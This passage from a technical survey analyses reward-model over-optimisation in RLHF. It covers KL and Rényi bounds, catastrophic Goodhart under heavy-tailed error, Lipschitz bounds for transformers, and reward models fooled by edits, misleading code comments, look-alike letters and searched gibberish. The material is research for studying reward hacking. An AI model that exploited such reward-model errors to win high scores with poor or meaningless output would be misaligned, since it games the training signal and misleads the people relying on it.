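This bound does not get worse as the number of coordinates grows. For example, if the coordinates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, σ is 1 in any number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two typical answers are then about 90 units apart, but a policy with a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference policy can be at most 4 units from it in Wasserstein distance.

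The inequality also applies directly to text if distance is the number of tokens that differ. If a reference model wrote n tokens independently of one another, σ would be √n/2, or 10 for a 400-token answer. Suppose no single token could change the score by more than 0.1. At 8 nats, the average gain would be at most 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 4 points, although rewriting the whole answer could change its score by 40. Real tokens depend heavily on one another, so this value of σ can't be assumed for real text. The 0.1 limit is also implausible for true preference when one token can turn a safe dose into a dangerous one.

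### Measuring the scores instead of the slope

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reaches a similar limit without any assumption about slopes. If the learned score is sub-Gaussian with parameter s under the reference model, then for every policy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big| \le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

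A slope limit and a transport inequality together guarantee that s is at most L_r·σ, so the Lipschitz result is a special case. Its bound is often looser, because a score that is steep only along a direction in which answers hardly vary has a large L_r but may have a small s. A developer can examine s by scoring a sample of the reference model's answers, which is much easier than finding the steepest slope of a neural network, but a sample gives little information about the extreme tail.

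For best-of-n sampling, the limit becomes s√(2(log n − (n − 1)/n)). At n = 1,000 that is 3.4 times s. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the limit is nearly exact in that case. Mroueh concludes that the growth of the score with √KL, which Gao and colleagues and others had observed, reflects the tails of the scores. A better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit. Somewhat fatter tails, known as sub-gamma, add a term proportional to the KL divergence. Mroueh presents them as a way to raise the limit, but a higher limit is a disadvantage if the fat tail comes from error in the score.

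*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for scores between 0 and some maximum R, where the gain is at most R√(KL/2). When the KL is 2 nats or more, this limit is at least R, which the gain can't exceed anyway because the scores are bounded.

These results limit the learned score. To limit the gold score, Mroueh also assumes that the reward model's overestimate grows by at least δ per nat. The resulting limit has the form s√(2·KL) − δ·KL′, where KL′ is the divergence of a policy optimised for the gold score itself. If the two divergences are similar, this limit has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), where d = √KL. But the downturn comes from the assumption about δ, so the theorem accounts for the curve's shape without predicting where it peaks.

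### Heavy-tailed error

The √KL limit fails if the scores have heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, the probability of a value above x exceeds e^(−ax) once x is large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average of such scores can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t, raise the probability of a score above t to c/t, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. The average score rises by roughly c, since an event worth at least t now happens c/t of the time. The KL divergence is approximately

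$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

As t grows, the first factor shrinks and the logarithm grows. Which effect dominates depends on the tail. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average by roughly 10 points.

| Probability of a score above t | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−√t), heavy-tailed | 0.67 nats | 0.092 nats | 0.0099 nats |
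| e^(−t), exponential | 9.7 nats | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| e^(−t²/2), similar to normal | 500 nats | 50,000 nats | 5 million nats |

Shifting probability towards rarer and more extreme outputs lowers the policy's KL divergence with the heavy tail, but not with the lighter tails.

The result carries over to language models because a policy can produce any distribution over whole texts with suitable next-token probabilities. If the error is heavy-tailed but true preference is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous average score and a KL divergence close to zero. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a tiny KL divergence can hardly change the average of a light-tailed quantity, so these policies are no better than the reference model in true preference. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem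 shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics.

If the error and true preference are independent and both light-tailed, and true preference has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true preference grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. Under slightly stronger conditions, the error's tail also determines what happens when one keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a rising threshold. Average true preference keeps rising if the error is sufficiently light-tailed, but returns to its ordinary level if the error is heavy-tailed, because a very high score is then most likely the result of one huge error.

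Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true preference is normal with variance 1. The error averages zero at every level of true preference, but it has variance 4 when true preference is between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero otherwise. The easiest way to get a very high score is then an ordinary output with a large error. Selecting for high scores therefore stops improving true preference. (The paper gives its limiting average as 0. It should be 1, because outputs near the top of the range need slightly less error to pass the threshold.)

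To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light-tailed distribution.

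Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the paper also reports a search for high-scoring token sequences, using an optimisation method normally used to attack chatbots. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a large gain in score for a small KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and a light-tailed score is good but not conclusive evidence of a light-tailed error.

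If reward models are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true preference are not independent, because optimising for high error activates features that people dislike. In the normal-length example above, length likewise raises the error and lowers true preference.

More recent work shows that training can produce heavy-tailed scores even if ordinary sampling does not. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The policy passed token sequences directly to the reward model, without the prompt. Such attacks can earn high scores with meaningless text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the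 scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score rose and then fell. This does not contradict the earlier measurements, because the theorem concerns the reference model's scores, and these scores came from a policy already trained to attack.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

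which grows quickly when a policy makes any output far more probable than the reference model does. For the policy that prints a string of probability e^(−100) 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.94 nats but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 91. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average score finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions, including the one in the first row of the table. In the attack experiment, the second reward model's score levelled off instead of falling when they used orders 2 and 4.

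### When a slope limit excludes heavy tails

A Lipschitz bound can rule out heavy-tailed error if the reference model rarely produces outputs far from a typical one. Let y₀ be a typical answer with error e(y₀). By the first inequality in this section, another answer can have an error above e(y₀) + t only if it lies more than t/(L_r + L_f) from y₀. Large errors are therefore no more common than correspondingly large distances. If distance from y₀ is light-tailed under the reference model, the error is too, so optimisation can't exploit heavy-tailed error to reach an unlimited score with little divergence from that model.

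The √KL limit requires a slightly stronger condition. According to Gozlan and Léonard, a transport inequality of this form holds exactly when the average of exp(b·d²) is finite for some b > 0, where d is the distance between two independent outputs of the reference model. Normally distributed coordinates satisfy this condition, but exponentially distributed lengths do not, even though they are light-tailed in the sense relevant to catastrophic Goodhart.

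If distance is heavy-tailed, a slope limit does not help. Suppose the probability that an answer is longer than x hundred tokens is 1/x³ for large x, and the score rises by 0.4 per hundred tokens. The slope is modest and constant, but the score is as heavy-tailed as the length. A policy could raise the probability of answers over a million tokens to one in a thousand with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, and those answers would add at least 4 points to its average score.

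Real systems cut answers off at a maximum length, so the distance is bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But this only gives a useful limit on the score gain if the maximum length is short enough. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens, the largest distance is 100 units, which guarantees a transport inequality with σ = 50. The score gain is then at most 0.4 × 50 × √(2·KL), or 4 points at a KL of 0.02 nats, which is too loose to noticeably restrict a policy.

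Even when a slope limit excludes heavy tails, it does not make the error independent of true preference. It can therefore rule out catastrophic Goodhart without reducing ordinary over-optimisation.

### The scale of the scores

Dividing every score by ten also divides the Lipschitz bound by ten, but the ranking of outputs stays the same, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answers. Multiplying all the coordinates used to measure distance by ten also divides the bound by ten. A developer who reports a low Lipschitz constant may therefore have only changed the units.

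Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does respond to the scale of the scores, but only relative to the penalty strength β. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, writes out the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimal policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Dividing both r and β by ten leaves this policy unchanged, so dividing only r by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. If a slope penalty only shrinks the scores, it therefore has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping early.

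Combining the penalty with the transport inequality shows which quantity matters. A policy that stays at the reference model gains nothing and pays no penalty, so the optimal policy's score gain must be at least β·KL. Its gain is also at most L_r·σ·√(2·KL). Together these give

$$\mathrm{KL} \le 2\left(\frac{L_r\,\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2, \qquad \text{loss in true preference} \le \frac{2\,L_f\,L_r\,\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

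Here L_r helps protect true preference because it limits how far optimisation moves the policy. Both limits stay the same if the units of distance change, or if the units of score change and β changes with them. In the normal-length example with β = 0.2, they allow 32 nats and a loss of 8 points. The optimal policy reaches 8 nats and loses 4 points, so the limits are loose but not unreasonable. With β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier, the same slopes would allow 128 million nats, so the slope limit would provide no practical protection.

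Some training algorithms remove the reward's scale. In its standard form, group relative policy optimisation divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's scores, so dividing all scores by ten has no effect. Wolf and colleagues similarly standardise reward functions before comparing their distributions, so that functions that rank policies identically count as equal.

The preference data partly fix the reward's scale. If people choose one answer over another 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula requires its score to be two points higher, and a gap one-tenth as large would wrongly predict 55%. If those two answers lie 5 units apart, the reward needs a slope of at least 0.4, so a lower slope limit makes the model fit the data less accurately. A useful report of L_r would also give such score differences, the spread of the coordinates and β.

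The objection applies to uniform rescaling, but a transformation that changes the slope by different amounts at different scores can alter what reinforcement learning does, even if it preserves the ranking. Zhang and colleagues raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The 8th power multiplies the slope by about 1,000 at a score of 2 and by about 0.06 at a score of 0.5, and it turns the tail of a normal distribution into a heavy tail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With the transformed scores, the gold score rose and then collapsed. The original scores produced no such clear split between the training score and the gold score.

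Flattening high scores is the reverse of this transformation, and Kwa and colleagues note that clipping or reshaping a heavy-tailed reward can avoid catastrophic Goodhart. They also warn against clipping or reshaping when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Accurate reward models with bad optimal policies

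So far we have assumed that the error near the data is small. Training gives a weaker guarantee, that the *average* error over the data is low. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when that is enough. They define a policy's regret as its shortfall from the best possible policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe if optimising any reward model with a low enough average error on it gives a policy with low regret.

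Any distribution that gives every output some probability is safe if the average error is small enough, but the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest output. If the rarest output has probability e^(−100), the average error must be below about 10⁻⁴³ of the range of scores. Fluri and colleagues prove that this requirement is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

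With a realistic error allowance, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose a bad policy produces only outputs whose total probability in the data is below the allowance. A reward model can give those outputs the highest scores and still keep its average error within the allowance if it is correct everywhere else. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The data may contain many harmful answers with low ratings but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If the reward model overrates that style, the policy can learn to use it. With an allowance of 1%, a hundred bad policies with no outputs in common are enough to make every data distribution unsafe, because the outputs of at least one policy must have a total probability of 1% or less.

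A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that in RLHF, the penalised policy can have high regret even when the reward model accurately predicts people's choices on the reference model's own answers. This can happen if, for every prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer. Language models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers, so this condition is easy to meet.

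These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model is compatible with the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues expect neural networks to do better than the worst case and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

A slope limit makes the construction harder because it rules out an isolated spike in the learned score. Suppose the reward model gives a refusal 3 points and the plain harmful answer −3, with a slope of at most 0.4 per unit of distance. If the emoji version lies 5 units from the plain one, its score is at most −1, and the refusal still scores higher. If it lies 20 units away, its score could be as high as 5. The protection therefore depends on the coordinates placing the two versions close together.

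Strong optimisation also makes the largest error matter more than the average one. Aminian and colleagues show this for soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(βr), where β now measures how strongly the choice favours high scores. Their guarantees use the error measure

$$\frac1\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta (r-f)^2}\big].$$

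This approaches the mean squared error as β approaches zero, and the largest squared error of any output as β grows. They found that softer selection reduced over-optimisation, especially when the reward model was poor.

A slope limit on the error links the average error to the maximum error. If the error is 1 at some point and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is at least 0.5 everywhere within 0.25 units. Suppose the data is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a single coordinate, and the point is well inside that range. This region then contains half the data, so the average error is at least 0.25, and a measured average of 0.01 would rule out such a point. With ten coordinates, the same region contains about 2.4 millionths of the data and adds only about a millionth of a point to the average error. A reward model could then obey the slope limit and have an average error of 0.01,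 yet contain thousands of such regions for a policy to find.

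## How steep real reward models are

The limits in the previous section depend on L_r, a Lipschitz bound for the learned score, and there are two ways to look for one. A *certified bound* is proved from the network's weights, so it holds for every input. *Observed steepness* is the largest change in output per unit of distance among the inputs tried. For transformers, which nearly all current reward models use, certified bounds are far too large to be useful. Observed steepness depends heavily on how one measures distance between texts.

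### Why standard attention has no global bound

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Tokens influence one another through self-attention, which makes each token's new list a weighted average of all the tokens' lists. The weights depend on dot products, so tokens whose lists point in similar directions get more weight. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that self-attention has no Lipschitz bound if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

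The simplest case has one number per token. Write x₁, …, x_N for the tokens and a for a learned constant. The new value of token i is

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

If x_i is 0, every weight is 1/N and f_i is the plain average. The slope of f_i with respect to x_i is then a times the variance of the tokens' values, plus 1/N. With a = 1 and three tokens with the values 0, s and −s, the slope at the first token is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. A slight increase in the first token shifts weight from −s to s, and the further apart these two values are, the faster the average moves. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single L bounds the slope for every input.

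Limiting the size of the inputs restores a bound on the slope, but the bound depends on that limit. Reward models accept only texts of limited length made from a finite vocabulary, so their slope always has some finite bound, and the size of that bound matters. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that for n tokens of limited size, the slope of one attention layer at any input is at most a constant times √n.

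Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that uses distances instead of dot products. Its slope is bounded for inputs of any size, although the bound grows with the number of tokens. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, covers this design and LipsFormer, which also replaces other parts of the transformer with Lipschitz versions. A developer would have to train a new model to use either, because popular reward models start from language models with standard attention, such as Llama and Qwen.

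### Composing a bound from layers

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch them by a factor of at most 12. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch distances. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

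The product of the layers' constants is usually much too high, because the change that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks without attention, so researchers use upper bounds instead.

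Transformers also have residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. Even if every block has a constant of 1, this addition can double the bound each time, giving about 17 million after 24 blocks. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use a weighted average in place of the sum. With N blocks, the block's output gets weight 1/N. If the bound before the block is L and the block's own constant is K, the bound after it is

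$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)L + \frac1N\,L K \;=\; L\Big(1+\frac{K-1}{N}\Big).$$

With 24 blocks, the overall bound is 1 for K = 1, about 2,100 for K = 10, and about 10³⁹ for K = 1,000. An attention block's K depends on the size of its inputs, so the calculation first limits the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and then combines the slopes.

### What a small bound costs

Newhouse and colleagues used this method to train transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. After every training step, they reduced the norm of any weight matrix that exceeded a chosen cap.

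| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No cap (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 was right about half as often as the standard one. Matching the standard model's accuracy took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

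The last column comes from a batch of 393,000 tokens. An activation of 160 is much smaller than a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would permit, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case and that their bound may be loose. But the true Lipschitz constant could still be large, because activations measure the size of the network's internal numbers, not how fast its output changes.

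Small bounds are achievable on easier tasks. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though that baseline may have been poorly tuned. Low bounds are also useful. Of two small image classifiers with the same 45% accuracy, the one with a bound of 15 withstood larger deliberate changes to the images than the one with a bound of 7,619.

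If a reward model's score has Lipschitz bound L, the bound would certify that an answer trailing another by two points must move at least 2/L units to catch up. With L = 10, that is 0.2 units. With L = 10²⁶⁴, it is 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁴ units, which is too small to be a useful guarantee. The earlier limit on how far the optimal policy can move, 2(L_r·σ/β)² nats, is equally uninformative when L_r is that large.

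Two later works describe the same difficulty. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies individual parts of a transformer, assumes a low Lipschitz constant for every block because nobody can currently prove one for real models. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial covering ten years of this research, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) still name attention as the exception to the rule that networks built from standard layers have a Lipschitz bound. They also note that a certificate guarantees stability, not correctness. If a reward model badly overrates an answer, a good certificate would prove that it also overrates nearby answers.

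### Observed steepness is a lower limit

*Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on compressed language models, notes that the product of layer constants is a loose upper bound on the network's true constant, while slopes measured at sampled inputs give a lower bound that reflects only those inputs. For the transformers above, the two bounds differ by many orders of magnitude.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* also measured the slope of attention layers in two language models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, the slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens. On inputs constructed to be steep, it grew as the square root, the fastest rate the theorem allows. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the slope by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 on the constructed inputs. Measuring only a sample of ordinary text can therefore understate how steep a layer gets. This matters more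 than usual for reward models, because optimisation favours high-scoring outputs that a random sample is likely to miss.

### Small edits

The most direct measure of distance between two texts is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It works for texts of different lengths, unlike the usual distance between lists of numbers. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that it satisfies the axioms of a distance, so McShane's extension formula applies to it.

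*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives the first method for computing a Lipschitz bound in Levenshtein distance, for convolutional text classifiers. The method multiplies constants for the character embeddings, each convolution and the final layer, and training keeps the product at 1. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier labeled 38.8% of the texts correctly and provably kept the same label after any single-character edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.9%. A chatbot's answer can differ by thousands of characters from the nearest answer in the preference data, and these classifiers are much simpler than a reward model.

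No such certificate exists for reward models, so the evidence comes from tests. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and recorded how often each still preferred the better answer. The table gives results for two models from the Skywork series. Each change applies only to suitable prompts, so the starting accuracy varies from change to change.

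| Change | Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | 83% → 79% |
| One letter deleted from 30% of words | 91% → 88% | 83% → 72% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% |
| Misleading comments added to program code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% |

The drop in accuracy does not track edit distance. Deleting a letter from nearly a third of the words lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3 points, while substituting look-alike letters, a change human readers cannot see, lowered it by more than 30. In the last row, both models did worse than chance when comments praised the worse program and criticised the better one, although the comments did not affect what either program does. When both programs carried the same criticism, the smaller model's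 accuracy stayed at 93%, so the contrast between the comments reversed its ranking.

A reversal also gives a lower limit on the slope. Suppose one answer leads another by two points, and deleting a six-letter word from each puts the second ahead. The gap has changed by more than two points, so at least one score has changed by more than one point, or more than a sixth of a point per deleted character. Scores can also change a lot without a reversal. Wu and colleagues found large score changes even for edits that hardly affected accuracy. They converted scores to a scale from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, which turns 5 and 10 into 0.993 and 0.99995, so changes among high scores may be larger than they look.

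Two further studies found failures under similar edits. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained reward models from Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on two safety datasets, then tested them on 512 examples from each dataset after adding padding, capitals, repetition or misspellings. The edits lowered accuracy, but by less on average after the researchers retrained the models on failures found using the reward model itself. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that adding one sentence of warning or reassurance can reverse the preferences of four reward models, including two from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Some of these reversals may not be errors, because a person might reasonably mark down an answer that includes a warning that it is harmful.

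### Paraphrases

A paraphrase can change most of the characters in a text without changing its meaning. If people value the original and the paraphrase equally, any difference between their learned scores is a difference in the reward model's error. Most other measurements of steepness cannot separate error from true preference, because a steep score may correctly reflect a steep preference.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by roughly 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the reward model. A language model paraphrased both the prompts and the answers, and the researchers checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand, so some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed an answer's quality.

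Accuracy on one wording is a poor guide to stability across wordings. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. On this test, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the better of two answers 70% of the time, and its rankings were 58% consistent across paraphrases. A much larger language model, asked to rank all the answers at once, was equally accurate but only 16% consistent.

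These texts are close to ordinary answers, so the errors don't come mainly from extrapolation. But the errors can still widen extrapolation bounds, as the ripple added to the length curve did earlier.

### High scores for poor, unusual text

The largest measured errors come from deliberate searches. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find answers that a reward model scores highly even though they are poor and unlike the reward model's training data. Human judges compared these answers with ordinary ones, using 50 samples for each method. A search counted as successful when the reward model scored the unusual answer higher but the judges preferred the ordinary one.

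| Reward model | Success of the trained search | Success of synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The highly rated answers included some that repeated the prompt, contained nonsense or had no punctuation. Most answers that fooled one reward model did not fool another. The low success rate of synonym swaps is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a swap succeeded only if the judges found the edited answer worse, and swapping synonyms seldom makes an answer worse. A swap that raised the score by five points without affecting quality would count as a failure.

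AI judges missed some of these errors. Only 24% of the searches against Llama-Nemotron counted as successes when Llama 405B judged them, compared with 83% when people did. An experiment that uses an AI judge instead of people could therefore understate over-optimisation.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched outside readable language for responses to use against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They collected eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

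| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish found by the first search | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish found by the second search | 43.8 | 100% |

Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the 26-point lead in the last row into odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. Random tokens scored badly, so being far from the data does not by itself produce a high score. As with the random sequences in the tail measurements described earlier, ordinary sampling did not reveal the high scores that a search could find. The searches had no KL penalty, so they show that the reward model can overrate such text but not that a policy would produce it in normal training.

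A function with a small slope could produce these scores. The random texts and the gibberish were each about 2,000 tokens long, so replacing about 2,000 tokens turns a random text into gibberish. The score rises by 47 points, an average of about 0.02 points per token. The actual rise is probably less even, since for the first kind of gibberish the score jumped when the reward model received the complete response. But a Lipschitz bound of 0.03 points per token, which sounds strict, would still allow these scores.

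A bound low enough to exclude them would also make the reward model useless. The Lipschitz bound must be at least 5 points per edit for the model to reflect the earlier change from "5 mg" to "50 mg", a single edit that lowered the score by 5 points. Over 2,000 edits, that bound allows the score to change by up to 10,000 points.

### Movement in embedding space

One could instead measure distance between the lists of numbers inside a network. The clearest measurement of this kind comes from *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024), which divides changes in reward by distances in the internal space of an image generator. For a reward that rates images' beauty, the median ratio was 0.0002 and the largest was 0.0025. The largest ratio for each reward tested was between 0.0018 and 0.0025.

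These small values are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that such rewards are Lipschitz in general. The images came from a generator that nobody had yet optimised against the rewards, so the largest ratio is only a lower limit on the true constant. That ratio was also 12 times the median, and a deliberate search might well find steeper places. The values may also be small only because of the units of distance.

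For text, the evidence suggests that distances between a reward model's internal activations can fail to reveal a reversed preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained a small classifier to tell pairs of answers whose ranking a paraphrase had reversed from unaltered pairs. The classifier used the difference between the two answers' activations at the twelfth layer, averaged over tokens. On 2,312 pairs about harmlessness, split between training and testing, its accuracy was between 51% and 56% for the four reward models, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to between 92% and 95% after a second network had separated the activations into many sparse features. The activations therefore contained a trace of the reversal, but ordinary variation between answers largely hid it. The test did not measure slope, but it gives little reason to expect that answers with similar activations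 at that layer have similar scores.

By contrast, the score is exactly linear in the last hidden layer, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to that layer is the length of the weight list w. If that length is 0.5, the hidden layer must move by at least 20 units for the score to jump by 10 points. A developer could quickly compute this constant and truthfully report that it is small, but a one-word edit could still change the score by 10 points if the earlier layers turned it into a movement of 20 units. Ruling this out requires a bound on the earlier layers, and Newhouse and colleagues got 10²⁶⁴ by multiplying those layers' constants.

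## Experiments that penalise steepness during training

Certified slope bounds for transformers are too large to restrain a policy, but a developer can still reduce a slope during training and check whether the results improve. Researchers have tried this on engineering designs, image generators and language models. They use the words "sharpness", "smoothness" and "flatness" for four different slopes, and Pfister and Bühlmann's framework concerns only one of them.

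Suppose a reward model gives an answer the score r = w·x, where x is the answer's length in hundreds of tokens and the weight w is 0.4. Suppose also that a policy with a single weight φ writes answers with an average length of 10φ.

- The slope of the score *in the output* is 0.4 points per hundred tokens. The extrapolation bounds use this slope.
- The slope of the score *in the reward model's weights* is x, which is 20 for an answer of 2,000 tokens. It measures how much the score would differ if training had ended with a slightly different w.
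- The slope of the expected reward *in the policy's weights* is 0.4 × 10 = 4.
- The slope *between neighbouring tokens* is 0.004, the change in score as the reward model reads one more token.

Lowering one of these does not necessarily lower the others. For example, if the policy's average length were φ instead of 10φ, the score's slope in φ would fall from 4 to 0.4, but the score would still rise just as fast with length.

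### Flatter surrogates for engineering designs

Engineers often have records of past designs and their performance but no cheap way to test new ones. They can fit a neural network, called a surrogate, to these records and search for the design with the highest predicted performance. The surrogate corresponds to the reward model, and real performance corresponds to true preference. The search tends to find designs whose predicted performance is higher than their real performance. The inputs are often continuous, such as the positions of a robot's joints, so the slope of the surrogate's output with respect to them is well defined and engineers can penalise it directly.

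Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, apply the penalty at every design the search visits. The search starts from the best recorded designs and takes 300 steps uphill. Before each step, RoMA makes a small change to the surrogate's weights θ that reduces

$$\|\nabla_x f(x_t;\theta)\| + \alpha\,\big(f(x_t;\theta)-f(x_t;\theta_{t-1})\big)^2,$$

where x_t is the current design and f is the surrogate's prediction. The first term is the slope in the design, and the second keeps the prediction itself from changing much. A slope penalty during ordinary training would act only at the recorded designs, whereas this one follows the search out of the data.

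Shrinking every slope by the same factor would have little effect here, because the search uses Adam, an update rule whose steps hardly depend on the overall scale of the gradient. The adjustment therefore has to change the direction of the search to make much difference.

Yu and colleagues tested RoMA on six tasks from Design-Bench, a standard collection that includes proteins, superconductors and robots. Each method proposed 128 designs, scored on a scale where the worst recorded design gets 0 and the best gets 1. RoMA's best proposal averaged 1.705 across the tasks, compared with 1.687 for the next-best method and 1.237 for plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate. RoMA's lead over the next-best method was larger for the median proposal, which averaged 1.103 for RoMA, 0.960 for that method and 0.862 for gradient ascent. However, two other methods found better superconductors, and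 plain gradient ascent did slightly better on one of the two robot-design tasks.

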